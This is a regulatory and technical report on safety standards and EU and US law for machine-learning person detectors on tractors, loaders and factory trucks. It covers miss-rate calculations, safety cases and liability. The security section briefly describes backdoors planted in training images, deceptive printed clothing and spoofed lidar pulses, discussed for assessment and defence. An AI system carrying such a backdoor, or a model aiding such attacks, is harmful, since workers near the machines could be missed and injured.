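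The American technical report B11.TR10 addresses AI used for machine safety. StandICT.eu's *B11.TR10-2020* (2020) describes it as guidance on functional safety in AI programming, and on communication between safety staff who know the machine's hazards and programmers who know what the AI can do. Guidance on communication can't replace a requirement, but it addresses a real problem, because a programmer may consider a recall of 99 per cent excellent, while a safety engineer sees one missed person in 100.

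DGUV Test's *General Principles for Assessing the Safety of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (DGUV Test Information 05, 2021) is more restrictive. The first of its ten principles is to prefer conventional technology wherever it can do the job. AI may support people in an assistance system but "cannot be rated as a safety function". The part that decides when a machine must enter a safe state has to comply with a functional safety standard such as ISO 13849-1. A driverless truck with a learned detector and a separate safety scanner fits these principles well, but a tractor that relies on its network alone does not.

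DGUV Test expected that it would revise or even drop the first principle as technology advanced. Class D of its 2026 principles, which covers assistance systems that count as risk reduction, seems to leave room for an approach that the 2021 document ruled out. A manufacturer still has to find a way to demonstrate the required performance level.

Many makers will probably avoid that route. DGUV Forum, the accident insurers' magazine, notes that companies can currently use AI in assistance systems without a rigorous safety proof. In the DGUV Forum (2025) editorial, DGUV director general Stefan Hussy wrote that testing AI for machine protection is complex and still needs much research and development.

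### Standards for the sensors

IEC 61496 covers light curtains, laser scanners and similar devices that protect people at machines. Testers use physical test pieces to check what a device detects. They also expose it to interference, which for a laser scanner includes bright lamps and a second scanner of the same design. The standard permits some interference to cause an unnecessary stop, but none to make the scanner fail to protect people. These tests deal with accidental interference, so passing them doesn't show that the scanner can withstand an attacker who predicts its pulses.

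IEC TS 62998 covers safety-related sensors more generally, including new types that have no product standard. Makers have to consider how dependably a sensor detects people under the conditions of its intended use, such as rain or sunlight. The IEC's 2026 draft on sensors that protect people, mentioned in the first section, goes further by limiting the loss of detection that such conditions may cause.

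TR 5469 presents both standards as a partial answer to the problem of specifying "person". They divide person detection into functions that engineers can measure, such as returning a value within a stated tolerance for a certain number of pixels. This works with any software behind the sensor. It may be enough for a depth camera that stops a machine for any object, but it covers only the first step for a learned detector. The network may still fail to classify a kneeling worker as a person when the sensor returns 200 correct distances on him.

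IEC TS 62998 treats a combination of several sensors as a sensor system that needs its own rating. Multiplying the sensors' separate miss rates would ignore shared causes of misses, such as dust. The combined rating should therefore be based on misses that the sensors have in common.

ISO 13849-1 addresses shared causes of failure indirectly, through a checklist that awards up to 100 points for precautions against them. A design needs at least 65. A camera and a lidar can earn 20 points for working on different principles, although dust affects both. The checklist suits relays and valves, which mostly fail together because of heat, voltage or contamination. For two optical sensors, counting how often both miss the same object in real dust would provide much better evidence.

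### Farms, building sites and mines

Farm and earth-moving machines have their own functional safety standards. ISO 25119 covers the control systems of tractors and farm machinery and grades them by agricultural performance levels, and ISO 19014 is the equivalent for earth-moving machinery. Both follow the approach of ISO 13849-1, in which designers assess the risk, derive a required level, and show that the hardware and software meet it.

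Neither appears to set a maximum miss rate for a person detector. ISO 19014 includes environmental tests for electronic components, which check that a camera survives vibration and dust but not that its network can recognise a worker through the dust. ISO 18497 and ISO 16001 cover detection itself, but their tests allow far more misses than the hourly limits would.

ISO 17757, which covers autonomous and semi-autonomous machines in mining and earth-moving, treats perception as a separate topic, alongside positioning, navigation and communication. It seems to leave the required detection performance to the risk assessment. This is less of a problem in a mine than on a building site, because the mine operator can fence off the autonomous area and register everyone who enters.

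Some makers use a road-vehicle standard instead, as LUIS Technology does with ISO 26262. A camera designed to that standard still has to fit into a machine built to machinery standards. Belliardi lists a planned part of IEC 61508 on how to treat hardware and software developed under ISO 26262. Until that part is published, the maker has to argue to the assessor, case by case, that such a camera is suitable for the machine.

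### A safety case for the tractor

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a widely used method for learned components, which Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021. It has six stages: defining the component's role, setting its safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. At each stage, developers produce evidence and an argument that it is sufficient.

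The table shows a short version for a driverless tractor, using the speed and braking figures from the earlier stopping example.

| Step | Claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The tractor could hit a person in the field | Risk assessment |
| Safety requirement | It stops from 3 m/s before reaching a walking person | Braking tests, proof of the braking logic |
| Detector requirement | It reports the person at 6.95 m or more and misses at most one in 5,000 | Calculation from a tolerable accident rate |
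| Data requirements | The data include adults and children, standing, kneeling and lying, in dust and low sun | Counts for each group, checked labels |
| Test evidence | No misses in 15,000 independent encounters | Trials, recordings from the fleet |
| Monitor | It slows the tractor to 1.3 m/s when dust cuts the detection distance to 3 m | Tests of the monitor in real dust |
| Residual risk | The remaining misses are rare enough to accept | Limits in the manual, reports from the field |

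AMLAS calls for data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. TR 5469 gives the reason that "what is not in the data cannot be learned." For the tractor, "complete" has to be defined by a number, such as 2,000 images of people lying in stubble. Otherwise, a maker with 20 such images could claim to have met the requirement.

The weakest step is the third, because every later step depends on the figure of one in 5,000. AMLAS starts from safety requirements that engineers have already set for the whole machine, and it provides no general formula for converting them into a detection rate. A simple one is

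m = T / (e × h)

where m is the permitted miss rate, T is the tolerable number of serious injuries per hour, e is the number of people the tractor meets per hour and h is the share of misses that end in a serious injury.

Suppose the maker tolerates one serious injury in 10 million operating hours. For a fleet of 1,000 tractors, each working 1,000 hours a year, that means one serious injury every ten years. If a tractor meets one person every 200 hours and one miss in ten leads to a serious injury, the highest tolerable probability of missing a person, m, is 0.0002, or one in 5,000.

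But the maker probably knows neither e nor h. In an orchard at harvest time, the tractor might meet someone every 20 hours. If the people it misses can't get out of the way, every miss could cause a serious injury. The permitted miss rate would then be one in 500,000, and the test would need 1.5 million encounters without a miss. Changing these two uncertain assumptions makes the requirement 100 times stricter, far more than most improvements to the network could make up for.

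A detector can also meet its limit on the average miss rate while missing the people in most danger. Suppose one person in 10,000 is lying on the ground, the detector misses all of these people but no one else, and the tractor seriously injures each of them. The overall miss rate is one in 10,000, half the allowed rate. Yet the tractor seriously injures someone every 2 million hours, five times as often as the maker tolerates. The detector requirement therefore needs separate limits for people who can step aside and people who can't.

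The same formula shows why keeping people away is effective. If fences and warning signs reduce encounters to one every 10,000 hours, a miss rate of one in 100 is enough, and about 300 trials without a miss can support it. The safety case then depends mainly on the fences, and the farmer has to know that. If he opens the field to walkers without changing the tractor, the evidence no longer supports the claim.

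To manage residual risk after the sale, DGUV Test wants manufacturers to keep collecting information from the field and to check whether it reveals new risks. For the tractor, the number of people it encounters would be among the most useful data to collect, because it would replace a guess in the formula with a measurement.

### Tampered software and false signals

Cybersecurity standards deal mainly with unauthorised access and changes. The IEC 62443 series covers industrial control systems, and DGUV Test refers to it for protecting individual safety components and the whole AI system. Belliardi quotes a draft from the series that defines security as freedom from unauthorised access and from unauthorised or accidental change, destruction or loss.

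IFA, the German accident insurers' institute for occupational safety, bases its *Grundsätze für die Prüfung und Zertifizierung des Schutzes vor Korrumpierung* (2026) on the draft standard EN 50742. The document contains 66 checks of a machine's protection against corruption, meaning tampering or accidental changes that could make the machine dangerous. The maker has to list all interfaces and software components, assess the threats and assign a security level to each safety-related function. The machine must log changes to safety software and settings automatically, and the tester tries to manipulate the log.

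These checks work for a neural network's parameters if the maker treats the parameters as safety software. An attacker who replaced the parameter file would change its checksum and leave an entry in the log. After an accident, an investigator could find out which version was installed. The log would not show what the network had detected, but makers would have a record of this if they followed another of DGUV Test's ten principles, which is to store the data behind each safety decision with a timestamp.

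The checklist offers little protection against tampering before release. If someone at a labelling company plants a backdoor in the training images, the finished network still has the correct version number and checksum. IFA asks for a list of software components but not a record of who supplied and labelled the images.

Existing security standards also do not fully address false physical signals. TR 5469 distinguishes inputs that break the software, such as by overflowing its memory, from inputs that make a model give a wrong answer while the software runs normally. Existing standards cover the first kind, but following them is not enough to deal with the second. A shirt printed to fool a detector clearly belongs to the second kind. A false lidar echo raises the same problem because an attacker can produce it without changing any files or having a password.

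None of IFA's 66 checks requires a tester to send a false signal to a sensor. A strict assessor might still ask about false signals, because the maker has to identify every accessible interface or connection that can affect safety, and the examples include optical connections. "Optical connections" probably means data links, but outside light can also affect the machine through a lidar window. A clearer definition in the final EN 50742 would settle whether the term covers lidar windows.

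If assessors do include sensor attacks, makers can't dismiss them as unlikely. IFA lets a maker consider how difficult a weakness is to exploit, but not how likely anyone is to attack the machine. Under TR 5469, however, it may be appropriate to omit protection if the only possible victims are the attackers themselves. This exception would cover someone who wears a deceptive shirt beside a loader, but not a saboteur who aims a laser from outside the fence.

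Better guidance may take time. According to BSI, TS 22440 will include only "general considerations" on security threats. A separate IEC framework for combining safety and security, TS 63069, is still in progress. Belliardi, speaking for himself and not the committee, considers security standards for AI-heavy manufacturing more urgent than the functional safety work, and further behind. In the meantime, a maker could extend the interference test in IEC 61496 by replacing the second scanner with a device that sends deliberately timed pulses and checking whether the machine still stops for a person.

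## What the law requires

Makers can usually choose whether to follow a standard, but they may sell a machine in the EU only if it meets the legal safety requirements. For loaders, factory trucks and many farm machines, the EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will set these requirements from 20 January 2027, replacing a directive from 2006. Its Annex I determines who has to assess a machine before sale, and its Annex III lists the essential health and safety requirements. Neither annex sets a maximum miss rate for a person detector.

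### Who assesses the detector before sale

Most manufacturers assess their own machines, sign a declaration and attach the CE marking. But a third party must assess products in the six categories in Part A of Annex I, as the European Parliament notes in its summary. Two of these categories concern machine learning. One covers separately sold safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. The other covers machines with such a system built in.

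The maker can choose between three procedures, each involving a notified body. In the first, the body examines one specimen of the design, and the maker ensures that every copy matches it. In the second, the body approves and monitors the maker's quality system, from design to final testing. In the third, the body examines each machine individually, which suits a one-off crane better than 1,000 loaders. Under the first procedure, the maker has to report any later change that could affect compliance, so retraining the network every three months could require a new examination each time.

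When a system is built into a machine, the compulsory assessment covers only that system. The wording leaves unclear where the system ends. If the notified body examines the network but not the brakes, no independent body checks that the loader stops in time after a detection at 6.95 m.

Protective devices that detect people are in Part B of the annex, whether or not they use machine learning. Their makers can avoid a notified body only by following harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. These are European standards that the European Commission has recognised by listing them in the EU's Official Journal. According to the minutes of the *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), an industry association asked about an exemption if such standards were late, and the Commission answered that this would not be legally possible. At the same meeting,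 the representative of the European standards bodies knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI.

| What the maker sells | If the network counts as self-evolving | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Separate detector that stops a machine for people | Notified body | Notified body, unless harmonised standards cover everything relevant |
| Loader that relies on a built-in detector | Notified body, for that system only | Maker alone |
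| Factory truck with a safety scanner and a network that only helps it drive | Maker alone | Maker alone |

The meaning of "self-evolving" therefore matters most for the loader in the second row, because it determines whether the maker has to convince an outsider that the detector works or can sign the declaration alone.

### Is a frozen network self-evolving?

The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". Intertek (2025), a testing company, points out that the vast majority of AI systems stop learning before use and then run with fixed parameters. Intertek's *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery* nevertheless argues for reading the term broadly, based on what a system can do rather than when it learns. On that reading, a frozen network may count if its training enables it to respond flexibly to new inputs.

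The purpose of Part A supports reading the two categories to include frozen detectors. The Commission is supposed to put a category there if the risk is serious and, for example, harmonised standards are missing or the methods for assessing the risk are uncertain. Both problems exist with a frozen detector. A narrow reading would also leave the two categories almost empty, because few makers would let a safety function keep learning in the field.

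The narrow reading seems to fit the wording better. Annex III requires makers to consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of self-evolving behaviour during the machine's lifecycle, but a frozen detector always gives the same answer to the same picture. The broad reading also makes "self-evolving" nearly redundant, since every trained network responds to inputs it has not seen before. Intertek sells assessments, so it has a commercial interest in the broad reading, although that doesn't make the reading wrong. A maker who relies on the narrow reading is still taking a legal risk.

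Official guidance has not resolved the dispute. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, last updated on 11 November 2026, the drafting group had not yet fully approved its text on AI safety functions or finished the text on autonomous mobile machines. The Commission still planned to publish the complete guide by the end of the year. The guide will not be binding, and only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

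The classification also affects what investigators can find out after an accident. For self-evolving systems that operate with some autonomy, Annex III requires the machine to record data on safety-related decisions and keep them for a year. If the loader's frozen network is not self-evolving, the maker only has to enable a five-year log of software versions and interventions, which need not include the network's detections.

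### Disturbances and false signals in Annex III

Section 1.2.1 of Annex III comes closest to covering every external cause of detector failure. It requires control systems to withstand intended and unintended external influences, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". Dust and glare are unintended influences, and aiming a laser at a lidar is a malicious attempt. *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, by the European association of farm machinery makers (CEMA), also describes the new rules as extending protection against external influences.

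The duty applies only "where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks", so a maker can argue that nobody would foresee a laser attack on a loader in a small quarry. That argument is weaker for satellite jamming, because thieves already use jammers. Wearing a shirt designed to deceive the perception system could also count as a malicious attempt, but a maker would probably call it unforeseeable at most workplaces.

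The same section requires protective devices to "remain fully effective or give a stop command". Taken literally, this means that if dust reduces the distance at which the camera detects people to 3 m, the camera is no longer fully effective and has to stop the machine.

Section 1.1.9, on protection against corruption, deals with connected devices, software and data. It clearly covers tampering with a neural network's parameters. IBF Solutions interprets it as covering interfaces to other equipment and connections over the internet. A false light pulse sent to a lidar uses neither and leaves the software unchanged. Someone could still argue that the resulting false distance is corrupted safety data, but the lidar has correctly measured the light that reached it.

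Section 1.4.3 requires the moving parts to stop if a component of a protective device is missing or fails. This applies if a camera cable tears, but not if a neural network fails to detect a worker in a clear image. Even then, the manufacturer must ensure that people cannot reach the moving parts.

Section 1.5.11 requires only that external radiation not interfere with the machine's operation. Light and radio waves are radiation, and the section makes no exception for deliberate interference, so it could cover a welding arc, a nearby scanner, a jammer or a spoofing laser. Manufacturers usually show compliance through electromagnetic compatibility tests, which expose electronics to ordinary radio interference but not to pulses timed to imitate an echo.

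| Section of Annex III | Dust | Glare | False laser or radio signals | Deceptive clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1.9 Corruption | No | No | Doubtful | No |
| 1.2.1 Control systems | Yes | Yes | Yes, if foreseeable | Yes, if foreseeable |
| 1.4.3 Protective devices | Only if a component fails | Only if a component fails | Only if a component fails | No |
| 1.5.11 External radiation | No | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |

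No court has tested these readings. The Commission's expert group endorsed provisional guidance on sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 on 5 November 2026. IBF Solutions describes it as guidance on corruption and cybersecurity, so it may not settle how those sections apply to physical signals.

A general principle at the start of the annex softens all of these duties. If the state of the art does not allow a maker to meet an objective, the machine must come as close to it as possible. European Commission minutes show that three industry associations relied on this principle when discussing the new rule on overhead power lines. A loader maker could use the same argument for detection in thick dust, but it would be less convincing if a competitor already sold a radar that worked in those conditions.

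### Machines without a driver

Annex III has separate rules for autonomous mobile machinery, which ensures its essential safety functions without an operator's permanent interaction. Such a machine must work in an enclosed zone surrounded by guards or protective devices, carry devices "intended to detect" people, domestic animals and obstacles, or do both if the risk assessment requires it. A detector that misses one person in 100 is still intended to detect people, so this rule alone does not give the notified body a minimum detection rate to apply.

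Where a machine has a supervisory function, the remote supervisor may only stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. The supervisor must be able to see the machine's movement and working area, directly or on a screen, and the protective devices must be operational. A remote restart that makes the machine ignore its existing detections for a minute, like the feature Sabanto is testing on tractors, would be hard to reconcile with these requirements.

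The machine must also alert the supervisor to dangerous situations and must not operate while the supervisory function is inactive. It can't alert the supervisor to a worker whom the detector has missed, so the control system has to perform the safety functions itself, even when a supervisor gives the orders.

### Why most tractors fall outside

The Machinery Regulation excludes agricultural and forestry tractors that fall within Regulation (EU) No 167/2013, the EU's type-approval law for farm vehicles. That law defines a tractor by its pulling power and its design speed of at least 6 km/h, without mentioning a driver. A cabless vineyard tractor that can reach 10 km/h is therefore probably still a tractor. A combine harvester, a slow weeding robot and a sprayer mounted on a tractor are all machinery. If the tractor and the sprayer each have a person detector, different laws can apply to the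 two detectors.

Under the tractor law, a national authority approves a type of vehicle before sale. The technical rules cover matters such as brakes, steering, the driver's view and rollover protection. They are written for vehicles with a driver and appear to contain no equivalent of the duty to detect people. A maker whose new technology doesn't fit the rules can apply for an exemption, which requires evidence of at least equivalent safety and the Commission's authorisation. The safety case for a driverless tractor could provide that evidence, but each authority would have to judge it without a common European limit on how often the system may fail to detect people.

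The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, affects tractors only indirectly. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the Commission must consider the act's requirements for high-risk AI when it writes future technical rules for certain sectors, including tractors. This duty has applied since 27 July 2026, but the Commission has no deadline for writing the rules. The law may therefore be least specific for driverless tractors, which gave rise to some of the earliest commercial learned safety functions.

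### Moving the AI requirements into machinery law

Machinery used to be in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, so the act's requirements for high-risk AI would have applied directly to a learned safety function in any machine that needed third-party assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to Section B, where only a few of the act's provisions apply. The Commission must now add corresponding requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that the legislators have empowered it to adopt. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

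The requirements to be carried over include those on risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. They could fill several gaps. The AI Act's article on robustness covers manipulated training data and inputs designed to make a model err, neither of which Annex III expressly mentions. Incident reports could give authorities their first systematic record of people whom a detector missed.

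The legislators made the change mainly to avoid overlapping rules. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that a maker should not have to assess an AI component under one law and then the complete machine under another. The legislators also promised protection consistent with the AI Act. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, members adopted the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

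The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) argues in Social Europe that the change leaves a gap in protection until 2028. Makers can use standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, but standards cannot create a protection that the law does not require. The ETUC also argues that the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplication. The preamble to the amending law supports this second argument, because it lists three articles that let makers combine the AI checks with their existing procedures.

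The claim about a gap is only partly right. The same law postponed the high-risk requirements for AI in products until 2 August 2028, so they would not have applied before then even if machinery had stayed in Section A. The ETUC also goes too far when it writes that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations, since Annex III already contains rules on self-evolving systems. The greater risk is that the Commission will miss its deadline or write weaker requirements, whereas until 2026 the AI Act's own requirements were due to apply without any further act.

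The ETUC's second concern is the definition of a safety component, which it illustrates with a forklift whose AI is meant to brake for people but fails to recognise a colleague. The European Union amended the definition to depend on the provider's intended purpose, and excluded systems meant solely for user assistance or convenience. Braking for people is clearly meant to prevent injury, so the forklift's system should still qualify as a safety component. A maker could more easily describe a camera as user assistance if it only gives warnings.

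The rule about third-party assessment may exclude more systems. The new requirements will cover only AI that the AI Act classifies as high-risk, and AI in products falls into that class only if third-party assessment is compulsory. If a frozen network is not self-evolving, the maker of a loader with a built-in detector needs no notified body. The detector would then not be high-risk, and the delegated acts would not apply to it, even if nothing else stopped the loader when people were in its way. The dispute over the undefined term "self-evolving" could therefore determine both who assesses the detector and which requirements it has to meet.

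As of early November 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published a finished delegated act. The European Parliament or the Council can block one within two months of receiving it, so the Commission has to finish well before August 2028.

It is also unclear how many notified bodies can assess a learned detector, and no public count seems to exist. In April 2025, Ireland asked the European Commission whether makers would need one body for machinery and another for AI. The Commission had no definitive answer, and the notified bodies had just set up a working group on AI safety functions. Moving machinery to Section B probably makes a second body unnecessary, and the new codes for AI assessors no longer include a machinery category. But these changes don't add assessors who know how to judge a training set. Before booking an examination, a maker should ask the body which learned detectors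 it has assessed.

Certificates issued under the old directive remain valid until they expire, so they could cover part of the transition for machines such as Embotech's driverless yard tractors. In 2025, however, the notified bodies were still discussing how this would work after January 2027.

### The United States and Western Australia

The United States does not generally require machinery to be approved before sale. Federal workplace law puts the main duty on employers, who must keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious injury. For earth-moving machines with an obstructed rear view, the construction rules require a reversing alarm or a person who signals that the way is clear. They don't require a person detector or allow one to replace the alarm or signaller, however well it works. The federal workplace safety agency doesn't enforce its rules on most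 farms with ten or fewer employees, which means many driverless tractors will operate without federal inspection.

American mining law has a more demanding rule. Since 2015, it has required certain underground coal-cutting machines to have proximity detection that stops them before they touch a miner. The system locates a device the miner wears, so it doesn't have to recognise a person by shape. The machine must not move if its part of the system is faulty. This rule is closer to what a worker needs than a general duty of care, but the approach works only where everyone wears a device, and a walker crossing a field won't be wearing one.

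California's long-standing farm safety rule requires an operator at the controls of self-propelled equipment in motion, with a narrow exception for slow machines that follow a furrow. In 2022, the state's standards board rejected a petition by the tractor maker Monarch to relax the rule. The rule does not specify how reliably a machine must detect people, but it also prevents a maker from replacing the driver even with strong evidence that its detector works. An operator can intervene when the detector misses someone, but only if he is still watching.

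Western Australia regulates autonomous mining mainly through the mine operator, who has to manage the risks of the whole site. After the water-cart collision described earlier, for example, the regulator criticised the mine's management. Designers, manufacturers and suppliers have legal duties too. A state code of practice, first published in 2015, covers separating autonomous machines from people, controlling access and managing changes. This approach is less suited to a building site, where people on foot have to work close to the machines.

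### Who answers for a missed detection

Suppose a loader runs over the worker kneeling behind a formwork board. Under the Machinery Regulation, its maker is responsible for showing that the loader met the essential requirements and for warning users about the remaining risks. If the maker has reason to believe that the loader does not comply, it must correct, withdraw or recall the machine. Authorities can demand documents and, where necessary, source code. However, the regulation defines source code as human-readable, a definition that fits the program around the neural network better than the network's millions of parameters.

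The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers compensation for harm caused by defective products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. The maker is liable even without negligence, but the injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Missing one worker doesn't prove that a detector is defective, because no detector finds everyone. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the maker refuses. Court-ordered disclosure could be important for injured workers, because the decision data that Annex III requires are only for the authorities.

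An integrator who combines machines into one working system, or sells a machine under its own name, takes on the duties of a manufacturer. So does a company that makes a "substantial modification", defined narrowly as a change that the original maker did not plan, that creates a hazard or increases a risk, and that requires new protective measures of a specified kind. If a dealer leaves the hardware unchanged but installs a detection network that misses more people, the change may not meet the last condition. A contract that states who may change the network, and who tests it afterwards, would be safer than relying on the definition.

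The employer has to provide safe equipment and a safe way of working, and buying a machine with a CE marking is not enough to meet this duty. If the employer uses the loader in dust when the manual excludes it, or removes the banksman because the loader has a warning camera, the employer will probably bear much of the responsibility. In Germany and many other countries, statutory insurance pays an injured worker regardless of fault and largely replaces claims against the employer. The insurer may then try to recover the money from the maker.

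The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) wants those who design, make and deploy the technology to remain responsible for it, not the workers beside it. That is reasonable, because those workers can do little about the detector's training data. Dividing responsibility between the maker and the employer is harder, because the maker controls the detector's miss rate while the employer controls how often people enter the danger zone. The employer can set a sensible limit on those entries only if the maker discloses the miss rate, and the Machinery Regulation does not expressly require that disclosure.
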